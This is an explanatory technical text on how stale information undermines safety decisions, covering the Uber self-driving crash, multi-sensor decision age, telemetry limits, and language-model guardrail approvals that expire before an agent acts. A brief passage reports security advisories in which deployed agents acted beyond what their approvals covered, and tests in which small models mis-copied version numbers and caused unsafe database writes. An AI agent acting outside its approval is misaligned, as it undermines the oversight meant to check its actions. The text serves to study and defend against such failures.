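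The second delay was deliberate. Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression", which held back emergency braking for one second so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. Like a longer averaging window, the wait reduces false alarms but delays the response to real ones, and a car moving at 17 m/s travels 17 metres in that time.

With 1.2 seconds left, the car could no longer have stopped in time, but it could have slowed down. If it was travelling at 17.4 m/s and had immediately braked at 5 m/s², it would have hit her at about 10 m/s, with less than a third of its kinetic energy. According to the NTSB, the system was designed not to use emergency braking merely to soften an unavoidable crash, and relied on the operator to intervene. But the alarm sounded only after the one-second wait, which left the operator 0.2 seconds to respond. Sounding it at the start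 of the wait would have given the operator one more second, though even that is barely enough for a person to react and brake.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and found that she would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching the road. It also criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its failure to guard against operators losing attention. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking because, according to IEEE Spectrum, the Volvo's radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors. After the crash, Uber made both features available again while its own system was driving.

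## Combining sensors whose readings differ in age

The vehicle calculations mostly dealt with one reading at a time, but many systems base each decision on several sensors, which rarely report at the same moment. Adding a second sensor can make the information behind a decision newer or older, depending on the rule that combines the readings.

### Two sensors and one alarm

Suppose two gas sensors monitor the same room. Each sends a new reading every 60 seconds with negligible delay, and nobody has coordinated their timing. Each sensor's latest reading is between 0 and 60 seconds old, and 30 seconds old on average. The ages of the two readings are like two random points on a 60-second line, which on average divide it into three equal parts. The fresher reading is therefore 20 seconds old on average, and the older one 40.

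The same figures apply to the detection delay. If a leak starts at a random moment, the first report comes after 20 seconds on average and the second after 40. An alarm that goes off at the first report is therefore 10 seconds faster on average than an alarm with a single sensor, while an alarm that requires both reports is 10 seconds slower.

The slower rule is still useful because it causes fewer false alarms. If each sensor wrongly reports gas 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both do so 0.01 per cent of the time, while at least one does so about 2 per cent of the time.

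A controller could also average the two readings. If the gas concentration is rising steadily, the average lags by 30 seconds, as a single sensor does, but has about 30 per cent less random noise.

The rules differ even more in how often they rely on very old readings. In the following table, readings older than 45 seconds count as too old to act on.

| Rule | Average age | Share of time above 45 s |
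|---|---|---|
| Use the fresher reading | 20 s | 6% |
| Use one sensor alone | 30 s | 25% |
| Require both readings | 40 s | 44% |

Monzon Baeza (2026), in *Decision Age*, extends this calculation to any number of sensors in command-and-control systems, where several sensors feed an automatic alarm. If n sensors share an update interval P and a delay d, and the rule needs readings from any k of them, then

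average age = d + Pk/(n + 1)

With ten gas sensors, the average is 5.5 seconds if the rule needs only one reading and 54.5 seconds if it needs all ten. The average cannot exceed 60 seconds because no reading gets older than that.

When sensors report at random times, there is no upper limit on the age of their readings. If each sensor reports once a minute on average, the oldest reading used by a rule that needs all n sensors is, on average, 60 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) seconds old. For eight sensors, that is 163 seconds, compared with 53 seconds if they report at regular intervals.

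### Decision age and critical age

Real rules can be more complicated, such as "radar and camera, or the drone alone". Monzon Baeza treats each set of readings that satisfies the rule as being as old as its oldest reading, and defines the *decision age* as the age of the freshest such set. If the radar reading is 8 seconds old, the camera's 1 second and the drone's 6 seconds, the radar and camera set is 8 seconds old and the drone alone is 6, so the decision age is 6 seconds.

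The *critical age* is the greatest decision age that the situation allows. In the paper's main example, a port wants to detect a fast boat before it has travelled 100 metres. At about 30 knots, the boat covers that distance in 6.49 seconds. The port has six sources of information:

| Source | New reading every | Delay | Greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1.5 s | 0.3 s | 1.8 s |
| Infrared camera | 1.7 s | 0.35 s | 2.05 s |
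| Underwater microphones | 2.3 s | 0.4 s | 2.7 s |
| Radar | 3.7 s | 0.5 s | 4.2 s |
| Drone | 8.3 s | 0.8 s | 9.1 s |
| Position reports from ships | 10 s | 1 s | 11 s |

The camera takes many pictures a second, but the alarm can use only the detections that the image software produces, and Monzon Baeza assumes one every 1.5 seconds. A designer who calculated the age of the camera's information from the frame rate would greatly underestimate it.

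The decision age rises steeply as the rule requires more sources:

| Sources required | Average decision age | Share of decisions above 6.49 s |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.75 s | 0% |
| Any three | 1.57 s | 0% |
| Any five | 4.22 s | 14% |
| All six | 7.10 s | 62% |

The maximum age of each source's readings explains these results. Readings from the four fastest sources are always less than 4.2 seconds old, so a rule that needs four sources never exceeds the limit. A rule that needs five must also use the drone or the ships' reports. The drone's reading is too old 31 per cent of the time and the ships' reports 45 per cent, so both are too old 0.31 × 0.45 = 14 per cent of the time. A rule that needs all six exceeds the limit whenever any source is too old.

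A faster camera would barely help, because under the five-source rule the two cameras together supply the oldest required reading in only 2.1 per cent of decisions, compared with 42 per cent for the drone. But if one camera fails, the rule needs all five remaining sources, including both slow ones, and the share of decisions above the limit rises from 14 to 62 per cent. Losing the ships' reports raises it only to 31 per cent. Fog that hides the boat from a camera would have the same effect as a broken camera, so the 14 per cent figure holds only when every source can see the boat.

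If the alarm requires all six sources, it can't sound when one fails. A designer has to decide in advance whether to require fewer sources after a failure, which would bring back some of the false alarms.

Monzon Baeza also estimates that, under the five-source rule, the time between readings accounts for 45 per cent of the average age, the need for several sources for 42 per cent, and communication delay for 13 per cent. With delays ten times as long, the communication share rises to 48 per cent. A faster network is therefore worthwhile only if the existing one is slow compared with the sensors.

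These results come from simulations, which agree closely with the formulas. They include no data from a working port, and four of the six update intervals are design assumptions. The critical age also applies only if the port treats an old position as the current one. If the port instead predicted the boat's position forward, as in the vehicle examples, it could use older readings as long as the boat kept its course.

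### Showing the age and limiting authority

An operator's screen may use the same symbol for a two-second-old position and a four-minute-old one. Monzon Baeza proposes displaying the decision age divided by the critical age, where a value above 1 means the information is too old. In the port, the values for those two positions would be 0.3 and 37.

The paper also suggests making an autonomous system's authority to act depend on the decision age. For example, a port could let a program launch a patrol boat without human approval only while the ratio is below 1. The system would record the age at each decision so that investigators could later check whether it had stayed within its authority. Monzon Baeza presents this as future work and leaves the choice of limit to policymakers. Such a limit resembles the expiry time of an approval, except that the clock starts when the sensors take their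 measurements.

### When an old reading is costly

Age alone is a poor guide to which sensor needs attention, because an old reading matters only if it could cause a serious mistake. In *Remote Safety Monitoring*, Ornee, Shisher and colleagues (2025) assign a penalty to each possible mistake. In their example, the penalty is 1,000 for mistaking a dangerous situation for a safe one and 5 for mistaking a safe situation for a dangerous one. If these were the only two possible mistakes, a monitor designed to minimise the expected penalty would report danger whenever the probability of danger exceeded 5/1,005, or about 0.5 per cent.

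The losses from missed dangers and false alarms also affect how many sensors should raise an alarm before the system acts. Suppose danger is present one time in a thousand, and a sensor detects it 90 per cent of the time but gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe situations. After one alarm, the probability of danger is only 1.8 per cent. The expected loss is about 5 if the system treats the situation as dangerous, and about 18 if it treats it as safe until another sensor confirms the alarm. The system should therefore act on a single alarm, even though that alarm is almost certainly false.

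Ornee and colleagues use such costs to decide which of several moving agents, such as cars or drones, a monitor should contact next when it can't contact all of them. Their simulated agents move randomly on a grid with 20 rows. Rows 1 to 6 are safe, rows 7 to 13 call for caution, and the rest are dangerous. An agent moves at most one row per time step. If a reading from five steps ago puts an agent in row 1, the agent must still be in the safe zone. But if a reading from one step ago puts an agent in row 13, the agent may already be in the dangerous zone. For the more mobile agents, the probability of this is 30 per cent.

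A monitor that always contacted the agent with the oldest reading would choose the one in row 1. The researchers' program instead calculates how much a new reading from each agent would reduce the expected penalty, now and later, and contacts the agents with the largest reductions. It therefore checks agents near a boundary more often. Contacting the agents with the oldest readings first led to an average penalty up to 1.84 times the program's when the researchers varied the number of agents, and up to 1.96 times when they varied the number of radio channels.

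The program needs an accurate model of how the agents move. If an agent assumed to be slow sped up, the program might leave it unchecked for too long because its last known position was far from danger. Setting a maximum age for every reading is cruder, but it limits how long such a mistake can last.

### Telemetry past its maximum age

*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes maximum ages for the readings used by a program that distributes AI work among data centres. The program must keep each site within its limits on power, carbon emissions and water use. Power meters may update every 30 seconds, grid carbon data every 5 minutes, and water readings every hour.

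If a decision needs all three and the delays are negligible, its decision age averages about 30 minutes, almost entirely because of the water readings. That sounds alarming, but water use changes slowly, and a reading from half an hour ago is probably still good enough. A power reading that old could be useless. A single maximum age of two minutes would suit the power meters but reject nearly every water reading, so Cruzes gives each measurement its own limit, which the operator sets. The response to a reading past its limit also depends on the measurement:

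| Measurement | Response when the reading is too old |
|---|---|
| Slowly changing, such as water use or outdoor temperature | Use a forecast with a wider range of uncertainty |
| Critical to safety, such as spare power or network capacity | Use a cautious value, such as the lowest of the past hour |
| No safe substitute, such as a fault alarm on a network link that may be switching to its backup | Make no new decisions until a fresh reading arrives |

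The lowest reading from the past hour can still be too high. Suppose a site's spare power has been falling by 10 kW per minute and stands at 400 kW when the meter stops reporting. The lowest reading is then 400 kW, but if the fall continues at that rate, only 300 kW is left ten minutes later. A safer method would start from the last reading and subtract the largest plausible fall for each minute since then.

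Holding off new decisions could overload a site whose power supply has dropped, because work already running there continues to draw power. Frequent holds could also stop the program from improving anything. If the program depends on 100 measurements that have no safe substitutes, and each is fresh 99.9 per cent of the time independently of the others, at least one will be too old in about 10 per cent of cycles.

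Readings also age while the program calculates. In the largest case that Cruzes timed, finding the best distribution of work took up to 60 seconds, so a power reading that was 30 seconds old at the start could be 90 seconds old at the end. The program also waits 5 to 15 minutes between decisions. To allow for this, it checks the limits against the conditions forecast for when its decision takes effect.

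Cruzes did not test the three responses to old readings. The paper's scenarios compare ways of distributing work under carbon limits, long network distances and water shortages, but none includes late or missing telemetry. It is therefore unknown how often the program would have to postpone decisions, or whether the cautious values would be cautious enough.

### When sensors go stale together

The average age of 20 seconds for the fresher of two gas sensor readings assumes that the sensors' timing is unrelated. If both sensors update exactly every 60 seconds, the gap between their updates never changes. If they update together, their readings are always equally old, so the fresher reading averages 30 seconds, the same as with one sensor. If they update 30 seconds apart, the fresher reading averages 15 seconds and the older one 45.

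Monzon Baeza advises against identical update intervals because the decision age then depends on when each sensor happened to start. If the intervals differ by a few per cent, the average decision age returns to the value in the formula. But a designer who can control the timing could do better by spacing the updates evenly when one reading is enough, or by synchronising them when the rule needs both.

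A shared network path can also make several sensors stale at once. Suppose a controller loses contact with each of two sensors 1 per cent of the time. It loses both at once only 0.01 per cent of the time if the failures are independent, but about 0.5 per cent of the time if half of each sensor's failures come from a shared network switch. Monzon Baeza notes that the paper's formulas don't cover shared links and processors.

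A shared clock can cause an error that is harder to notice. If both sensors take their timestamps from a clock that is 40 seconds ahead of the controller's, a 50-second-old reading appears to be only 10 seconds old. Comparing the sensors doesn't reveal the error, because both have it. A controller can often detect that the clock is ahead by checking for negative ages, since a brand-new reading would appear to be −40 seconds old. This check would miss an offset smaller than the network delay.

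A cache can hide the age of a reading. A gateway between the sensors and the controller may store the last good value from each sensor and repeat it if the sensor stops reporting. The repeated values arrive on schedule, so a controller that checks only arrival times will treat them as fresh. The program Cruzes describes also fills some gaps with last known values, but its telemetry carries timestamps from the source, which show the true age as long as the gateway passes them on unchanged. An exactly repeated value from a noisy sensor is also a warning sign.

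Adding sensors behind the same cache can even make the decision worse. Suppose three meters measure the power on one line, and the controller uses the middle value to guard against a single faulty meter. Two of the meters report through a gateway that has been repeating a cached value of 900 kW for five minutes. The third has its own connection and correctly reports 1,010 kW. The middle value is 900 kW, so the controller ignores the only up-to-date reading. To avoid this, it has to discard readings past their maximum age before choosing the middle value.

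## Language-model approvals that expire before use

An approval, like a sensor reading, can go out of date. A *guardrail* is a check that approves or rejects an AI system's proposed action before the system carries it out. Some guardrails are language models that receive a description of the current state and the proposed action, then take a second or two to return a yes or no. If the state changes in that time, an approval that was correct for the state the model saw may be wrong when the action takes effect.

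Security researchers call this the *time-of-check to time-of-use gap*, the interval between checking a condition and acting on it, during which the condition can change. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) takes the definition from a 1996 paper on programs that open files. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case, in which a program with special privileges checks that a file is safe to open and then opens it by name. If an attacker makes the name point to another file between the check and the opening, the program opens a file it never checked.

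With a language model, the gap between decision and action lasts seconds, so ordinary changes can happen during it without any attacker. A shopping agent may decide to buy an item because the price is below the user's ceiling, and the price may change before the agent clicks. Jiang and colleagues count only changes that alter what the action does. They would not count a new advertisement loading at the bottom of the page, because the click still buys the same item at the same price.

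Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for three deployed commercial agent products. In five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval didn't cover what the agent did. There is little research so far on the gap between approval and use in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, has only two papers in that category.

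### From seconds to control steps

The harm a delay can do depends on how fast the controlled system changes, so it helps to measure the delay in control steps. If a controller acts every 0.25 seconds and the model takes two seconds to approve an action, the system will be eight steps past the state the model checked when the action is applied.

The time a check takes also varies. In tests of *Parallax* (2026), a security design for AI agents, the median check by a language model took 2.1 seconds. Five per cent took more than 3.4 seconds, and one per cent took more than 4.8. At 0.25 seconds a step, these times are 9, 14 and 20 steps, rounded up. If a designer allows only for the median time, about half the checks will take longer than planned.

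Checks that only match an action against written rules took less than a millisecond in the same tests, so most of the gap comes from having a language model judge the action. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a similar ranking for robots. Over a whole task, rules alone added practically no time, small specialised models added at most 0.6 seconds, and a guardrail that reasoned about every movement added 22.8 seconds.

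An approval's age is measured from the time of the reading the model based it on. A controller that stamps each approval with its arrival time would treat an eight-step-old judgement as new. Any wait between the approval and the action adds to the age.

### How often approvals go stale

In August 2026, researchers published measurements from five simulators of *self-adaptive systems*, which adjust their own settings as conditions change. One of them, DeltaIoT, simulates a network of wireless sensors that must limit packet loss, the share of messages that never arrive. The researchers recorded each system's states and the actions its controller proposed, then checked each action against the state when it was proposed and against the state several steps later. A fixed program made both checks, so a changed verdict always meant that the state had changed.

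After eight steps, the verdict had changed for between 5.3 and 48.4 per cent of all proposed actions, depending on the simulator. This includes rejected actions that had become acceptable as well as approved actions that had become unacceptable. It measures how quickly verdicts become outdated, but wrongly holding back an action is usually less dangerous than carrying one out on an old approval.

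The researchers therefore also looked at just the approvals that were correct when given. After eight steps, 3.4 to 24.7 per cent of these had expired, meaning that the approved action was no longer acceptable.

In a third measurement, four language models acted as the guardrail in DeltaIoT. Between 11.5 and 36.8 per cent of their approvals were invalid eight steps later, but this includes approvals that were wrong from the start. Suppose a model gives 100 approvals, and ten are wrong when given and stay wrong. If 24 per cent of the other 90 expire, about 22 more become invalid, and the total is 32 per cent. A more accurate model could avoid the first ten errors but not the other 22, and it would probably add to the 22 if it took longer to answer. Two of the four models had only about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so approvals that were wrong from the start may well be a large part of the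 total.

The lowest of the four rates, 11.5 per cent, is below the 24 per cent of correct approvals that expired in the same simulator. This is possible because each model approves a different set of actions. A model that approves only actions far from the limit has few approvals that can expire, though it also turns down a lot of useful work.

*ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) describes the real network behind DeltaIoT, which has 15 battery-powered devices on a university campus in Leuven. In one configuration, the devices exchange messages in cycles of 9.5 minutes. If one simulator step represents one such cycle, eight steps last 76 minutes. A two-second check would then finish within the same step, and hardly any approvals would expire. The 24 per cent figure would describe an approval that waits for more than an hour, perhaps because a person has to countersign it. The August researchers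 note that eight steps do not represent the same duration in each simulator.

The campus network's own requirement is also looser than a limit on single readings, because it caps average packet loss over 12 hours at 10 per cent. Twelve hours contain about 76 cycles. If packet loss was 6 per cent in 68 of them and 22 per cent in the other eight, the average would be 7.7 per cent, which meets the requirement. If the simulated check applies the limit to each reading separately, some of the approvals it counts as expired would be harmless.

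The replay adds another uncertainty. The researchers compared an old action with a later state from the recording, but in a real system, acting late would change the later states. If the controller had waited eight steps before each action, the expiry rate could have been higher or lower.

### Dividing the distance to the limit by recent movement

The researchers propose a remedy called the Freshness-Bounded Shield, which estimates how many steps each approval will stay valid:

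validity horizon = (limit − reading) / volatility

Here volatility is a smoothed average of how much the reading has recently changed per step. If the approval is older than its horizon when the controller is ready to act, the controller drops it and uses a fallback. The shield works out how old an approval can be for a given margin, which is the reverse of the safety-margin calculation, where the age is given and the required margin is worked out.

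Suppose the limit on packet loss is 0.10, the volatility is 0.004 per step, and the approval is used after eight steps. A reading of 0.06 is 0.04 below the limit, so the approval is valid for ten steps and passes. A reading of 0.08 is only 0.02 below the limit, so the approval expires after five steps and triggers the fallback.

With the check times from Parallax and steps of 0.25 seconds, the highest readings that still pass are as follows.

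| Check | Steps | Highest reading that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 1 | 0.096 |
| Language model, median | 9 | 0.064 |
| Language model, 95th percentile | 14 | 0.044 |
| Language model, 99th percentile | 20 | 0.020 |

An approval based on a reading of 0.06 would therefore pass after a typical check but fail after one of the slowest 5 per cent of checks. A slow guardrail also narrows the range in which the system can operate, even when every approval is correct.

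The division counts every recent movement as movement towards the limit. This is right for a reading that rises steadily by 0.004 per step, because it goes from 0.08 to 0.112 in eight steps and the shield should block the action. If the reading instead moves up or down by 0.004 at random, the chance that it is above the 0.10 limit after eight steps is only 3.5 per cent. The shield blocks that action too, so it is rather cautious about readings that wander without a trend.

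The shield's estimate of how long an approval stays valid is not cautious enough when conditions suddenly get worse, because recent volatility doesn't limit how fast they can change next. Suppose interference starts just after the check and packet loss rises by 0.02 per step from the measured 0.06. Packet loss passes the limit on the third step and reaches 0.22 on the eighth, but the shield still accepts the approval because it had estimated that the approval would stay valid for ten steps. Later approvals can also last too long, because smoothing makes the volatility estimate lag. If each new change has a weight of one tenth in the average, five increases of 0.02 in a row raise the volatility estimate only to about 0.011, roughly half the true rate.

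A long calm period makes this worse. If volatility has fallen to 0.0001 per step, the same reading of 0.06 gives a horizon of 400 steps, and very little evidence supports a horizon that long. An operator could set a fixed maximum age for all approvals, however calm the system has been.

The shield also tracks only one quantity. An approval that depends on both packet loss and battery charge could expire because a battery ran low, and the packet-loss calculation would not show it.

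### Results in the five simulators

The researchers compared the shield with two reduced versions, one that uses only the distance to the limit and one that uses only volatility. The table gives the share of correct approvals that had expired after eight steps.

| Simulated system | No shield | Distance only | Volatility only | Full shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT (wireless sensors) | 24.0% | 0% | 23.9% | 0% |
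| SimTune (cloud resources) | 24.7% | 0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| mRUBiS (self-repairing software) | 13.8% | 0% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| SWITCH (machine-learning service) | 6.8% | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Simdex (job dispatcher) | 3.4% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Using only volatility barely helps in three of the five systems. A reading that holds steady at 0.099 has low volatility, but a tiny movement would take it past the limit. Using only distance from the limit results in no expired approvals in any system, which is better than the full shield. But this rule treats stable and volatile systems the same, so making it safe for volatile systems means blocking many harmless actions in stable ones.

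The expiry rate doesn't reflect this drawback, because it covers only the approvals that a rule lets through. A rule that blocked 99 approvals out of 100 and let through one that stayed valid would have an expiry rate of zero. The researchers therefore also compared the average reward, the simulator's score for how well the system did its job, but only for DeltaIoT with approvals eight steps old. Rewards there are negative, so closer to zero is better. The full shield scored −960, volatility alone −965, distance alone −1,050 and a fixed deadline −1,200.

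The system without any shield also scored −960. The shield therefore removed every expired approval without measurably lowering the reward, which is a good result, but it didn't measurably raise the reward either. Either the fallback lowered the reward about as much as the bad actions it replaced, or the reward barely reflects the harm done by expired approvals. The second possibility would make the reward a poor test of safety, though still a fair test of whether the shield interferes with performance.

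The comparison with the fixed deadline is probably less informative than it appears. If every approval in the test was eight steps old, a fixed deadline could only accept all of them or none. Accepting all would have given the same −960 as no shield, so the −1,200 appears to come from using the fallback every time. With check times that vary as widely as Parallax's, a fixed deadline would accept some approvals and might do considerably better.

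The largest gap in the evidence is that the researchers never ran the shield on a language model's own approvals. They tested the shield with the fixed checking program, and they tested the language models without the shield. If the shield were used with a language model, it could at best remove the approvals that expire. An approval that was wrong from the start can still look fresh. And because the shield's rule measures distance to the limit, it would give little protection to a model that tends to err far from the limit.

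### Fixed deadlines and guaranteed ones

Computer systems commonly grant a user or service permission through a token, a digital pass that stops working after a fixed time, such as an hour. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that such a token can outlive the task it was meant for, or expire in the middle of it. Shorter lifetimes reduce the first problem but worsen the second. If an agent has to ask for approval too often, people tire of the requests and start granting broad permissions that the agent can reuse.

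Many agents lack even a crude deadline for approvals. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found only a few that deal directly with what an agent is allowed to do. The works contain mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none that make permissions expire with age.

A fixed deadline needs only a clock, so it works even for approvals such as permission to send an email, where there is no obvious way to measure how far the state is from a limit. The shield needs a numerical limit, regular readings and a usable estimate of how fast the readings change, so it suits power, temperature or packet loss much better than a user's changing wishes.

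If a designer also knows how fast the system can change, the expiry time can become a guarantee. *EnergyShield* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023) develops this for self-driving cars that save energy by sending sensor data to nearby computers, which run a large neural network and return steering and acceleration commands. With each request, an onboard monitor calculates how long the car can keep its current controls and still be able to avoid an obstacle. If no answer arrives by then, the car's own computer takes over.

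The monitor is built on a control barrier function like the one that kept the delivery robot behind its line. The smallest safe distance from the centre of an obstacle depends on where the car is heading:

smallest safe distance = R / (σ cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)

R is the radius of the area the car must not enter, and ξ is the car's heading, from 0° when it points directly away from the obstacle to 180° when it points straight at it. The number σ, between 0 and 1, depends on properties of the car. With R = 4 metres and σ = 0.5, the car may come as close as 4 metres to the centre when it points away from the obstacle, but must stay at least 8 metres from the centre when it points straight at the obstacle, because it needs room to turn.

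Suppose the car is 20 metres from the centre and can't go faster than 10 m/s. However it steers, it needs at least (20 − 8)/10 = 1.2 seconds to come within 8 metres, so waiting 1.2 seconds for an answer is always safe. The Freshness-Bounded Shield would divide by the car's recent speed instead. At a recent speed of 3 m/s, the shield would allow (20 − 8)/3 = 4 seconds, and a car that accelerated hard could enter the forbidden area before the approval expired.

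Odema and colleagues' own calculation uses a more detailed model of the car's motion and stores the results in a small lookup table. In simulations, the car sent out much of its computing when far from obstacles and did all of it on board when close to one. It avoided every obstacle and used 24 to 54 per cent less energy on the neural network than a car that ran everything on board.

The guarantee holds only if the model of the car's motion is correct. No comparable equation exists for a software service or a group of users, so the August researchers used recent volatility instead and describe their shield as a heuristic.

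### Choosing the fallback

Asking the language model again after an approval expires may never produce a usable one. If the reading is 0.08, an approval lasts five steps, so a check that takes eight steps will produce an expired approval every time unless the reading moves away from the limit or fluctuates less. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar problem on websites, where an agent that keeps resubmitting expired one-time codes can lock itself out. The system therefore needs an action it can take without waiting for the model.

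Doing nothing is a common choice, but in a control system it can mean either repeating the last command or sending a command of zero. If a car was braking for an obstacle, repeating the command keeps the brakes on, while a zero command releases them. If the car was accelerating towards the obstacle, repeating the command is worse than sending zero.

Engineers have studied whether wireless control systems should apply a zero command or repeat the last command when a message is lost. *Formation Control in Multi-Agent Systems Over Packet Dropping Links* (2015) reports that neither option is better in general and that designers have to simulate or test both. A compromise is to repeat a reduced version of the last command. *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation* (2025) compared zero with 92.1 per cent of the last command. Zero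 had the lower average cost, but the system's behaviour was less stable. An operator who looked only at average cost would choose zero, which might turn out badly after a long run of lost messages.

DeltaIoT has a more active fallback. According to Weyns and Iftikhar, when no valid option is available, every device transmits at full power and sends copies of its messages along all its routes. This normally keeps packet loss low, but it drains the batteries, so it would be a poor choice if approvals expired several times a day. It could also increase packet loss if heavy traffic caused the losses in the first place, because devices drop messages that arrive when their queues are full, and the extra copies help to fill those queues.

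## Agents that change records they read earlier

The Freshness-Bounded Shield has to estimate how long an approval will stay valid. That estimate isn't needed when an agent changes a database record, because the database can check the record at the moment of writing. The designer still has to decide what the database should check. Rejecting every write to a record that has changed since the agent read it blocks safe work, while checking only a few chosen facts can miss a danger the designer didn't foresee. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error.

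### A data snapshot at version 17

Suppose an agent manages a dataset that has several saved copies, called snapshots. Promoting a snapshot makes it the copy that other programs use. The agent reads one snapshot's record, which shows that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet and that policy allows promotion. The record is at version 17, and the version number goes up by one whenever someone changes the record. The agent thinks for a few seconds and then asks to promote the snapshot.

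An agent may read a snapshot's record and, seconds later, change it to promote the snapshot. In between, another program may have updated the record. If the update recorded a failed validation, promoting the snapshot would be a mistake. If it only changed an audit field, promotion is as safe as before.

Zheng and colleagues compare three checks. A whole-database check blocks the write if anything in the database has changed since the agent read from it. A version check blocks the write if the record the agent is changing has changed since then. A condition check tests the facts that make promotion safe, regardless of version numbers: the snapshot has passed validation, it is intact, it has not yet been promoted, and policy allows the promotion.

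| Change before the write | Whole-database check | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Audit update, version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Telemetry note elsewhere, version 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The program includes each check in the write itself by sending the database one instruction, such as "set promoted to true where the version is 17" or "set promoted to true where validation is passed and promoted is false". The database tests and changes the record in a single step, and leaves it unchanged if it no longer meets the condition. This closes the time-of-check to time-of-use gap for that record. If the program instead reads the record, confirms that it is safe and then sends an ordinary write, a short gap remains between the check and the write.

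### Forced races on sixteen operations

The researchers tested sixteen operations, including restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file, granting a role and disabling the account of someone who has left. They tested each operation under 11 conditions: five kinds of harmful change, such as a withdrawn permission or an action that had already succeeded without the agent seeing it, a harmless counterpart to each, and no change. They ran 20 trials of each combination, for a total of 16 × 11 × 20 = 3,520 attempts per method.

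The tests ran on a PostgreSQL database. To create the worst case, a second program made its change after any separate check and immediately before the write. Another program then used the database's log to classify each write as safe or unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct write, no check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate earlier check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
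| Whole-database check | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The middle column is a share of the 1,600 attempts with a harmless change, and the others are shares of all attempts.

Several of these figures follow from the design of the test. Both unprotected methods failed 45.5 per cent of the time because five of the eleven situations were harmful and the methods failed in every one of them. The version check blocked 80 per cent of harmless changes because four of the five kinds of harmless change raised the record's version number. The percentages could be very different in a real database, which has its own mix of changes.

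The condition check never blocked a write after a harmless change, and its 74.4 per cent rate of safe completion reflects 900 tasks that stayed undone after harmful ones. It correctly refused to write after all 1,600 harmful changes. In the other 700 cases, the second program had already left the record in the right state, which the researchers count as a safe completion. The agent's own write completed 54.5 per cent of tasks under the condition check, 18.2 per cent under the version check and 9.1 per cent under the whole-database check.

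### A refund that waits for approval

When a write is blocked needlessly, the agent has to plan again and perhaps get another approval from a person. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, give the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and then waits for approval. Their program, ATR, stores the conditions that justify the refund. When something changes, it re-checks the conditions that the change could affect and chooses one of four responses.

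| Change while the refund waits | Response |
|---|---|
| The limit falls to £90 | Keep the refund |
| The customer changes their display name | Update the name and keep the refund |
| A correction shows that the item was not defective | Plan again |
| The limit falls to £50, or another worker issues the refund | Block |

In 210,000 test runs, a program that replanned after any version change did so in all 84,000 runs where the action was still justified. ATR never replanned in those runs, and neither program released an unsafe action. But the runs repeat only 15 cases, the researchers wrote the conditions and the correct answers from the same rules, and no language model was involved. The result shows that ATR applies its rules correctly, but it is still unknown how often people or models would write complete rules for real work.

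Re-checking every condition gave the same outcomes as ATR's selective re-checking, and took only 2.6 milliseconds even with 4,093 recorded readings. The simpler method is therefore fast enough for an agent that thinks for seconds or waits an hour for a person.

### Version numbers supplied by the model

A version check depends on which version the agent read, and relying on the agent to report that version is risky. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposals from three small open models. Each proposal included an action, a record and the record's expected version number. When the database checked the record against the model's number, 4.9 per cent of all decisions ended in an unsafe write. There were no unsafe writes when the database instead used the number stored at the time of reading by the agent's *runtime*, the program that runs the model and passes on its requests.

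A small copying error is enough to cause the failure. The model sees version 17 but writes 18. A failed validation then raises the record to version 18, so the numbers match and the write goes through.

The average unsafe-write rate of 4.9 per cent across three models comes entirely from Phi-4-mini. In 43.7 per cent of its proposals, Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and 14.7 per cent of its decisions ended in unsafe writes. The other two models had no unsafe writes. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, had an unsafe-write rate of 14.8 per cent in one set of proposals and 31.7 per cent in another. With no check, 41.7 per cent of its decisions would have been unsafe, so the version check stopped only about a quarter of them in the worse set.

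Larger models copied the number more reliably, but the runtime already has it, so there is no reason to depend on the model. The model's stated confidence doesn't help either, since the change that makes an action unsafe usually happens outside the model's input. The models rated their confidence in the top tenth of the scale for 87 per cent of their proposals, and their ratings were hardly better than chance at separating safe proposals from unsafe ones.

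### Dangers missing from the conditions

The condition check allowed no unsafe writes when its conditions covered the danger. The researchers also tested five dangers that they had deliberately left out of the conditions, with 20 trials each, and the check let every one through.

| Action | Change before the write | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a snapshot | Someone promotes a newer one | Blocks | Allows |
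| Grant a role | The approval expires | Blocks | Allows |
| Replace a leaked credential | Another replacement starts | Blocks | Allows |
| Delete an unused file | A new job starts to use it | Allows | Allows |
| Add workers to a job | The worker quota runs out | Allows | Allows |

In the top three rows, the change was to a field that no condition mentioned. The version check blocked these writes because it reacts to every change in the record, which is also why it blocks so many harmless writes. In the last two rows, the change was in another table, so the record's version stayed the same and the version check missed it. The whole-database check also missed these two changes because its change counter didn't cover those tables.

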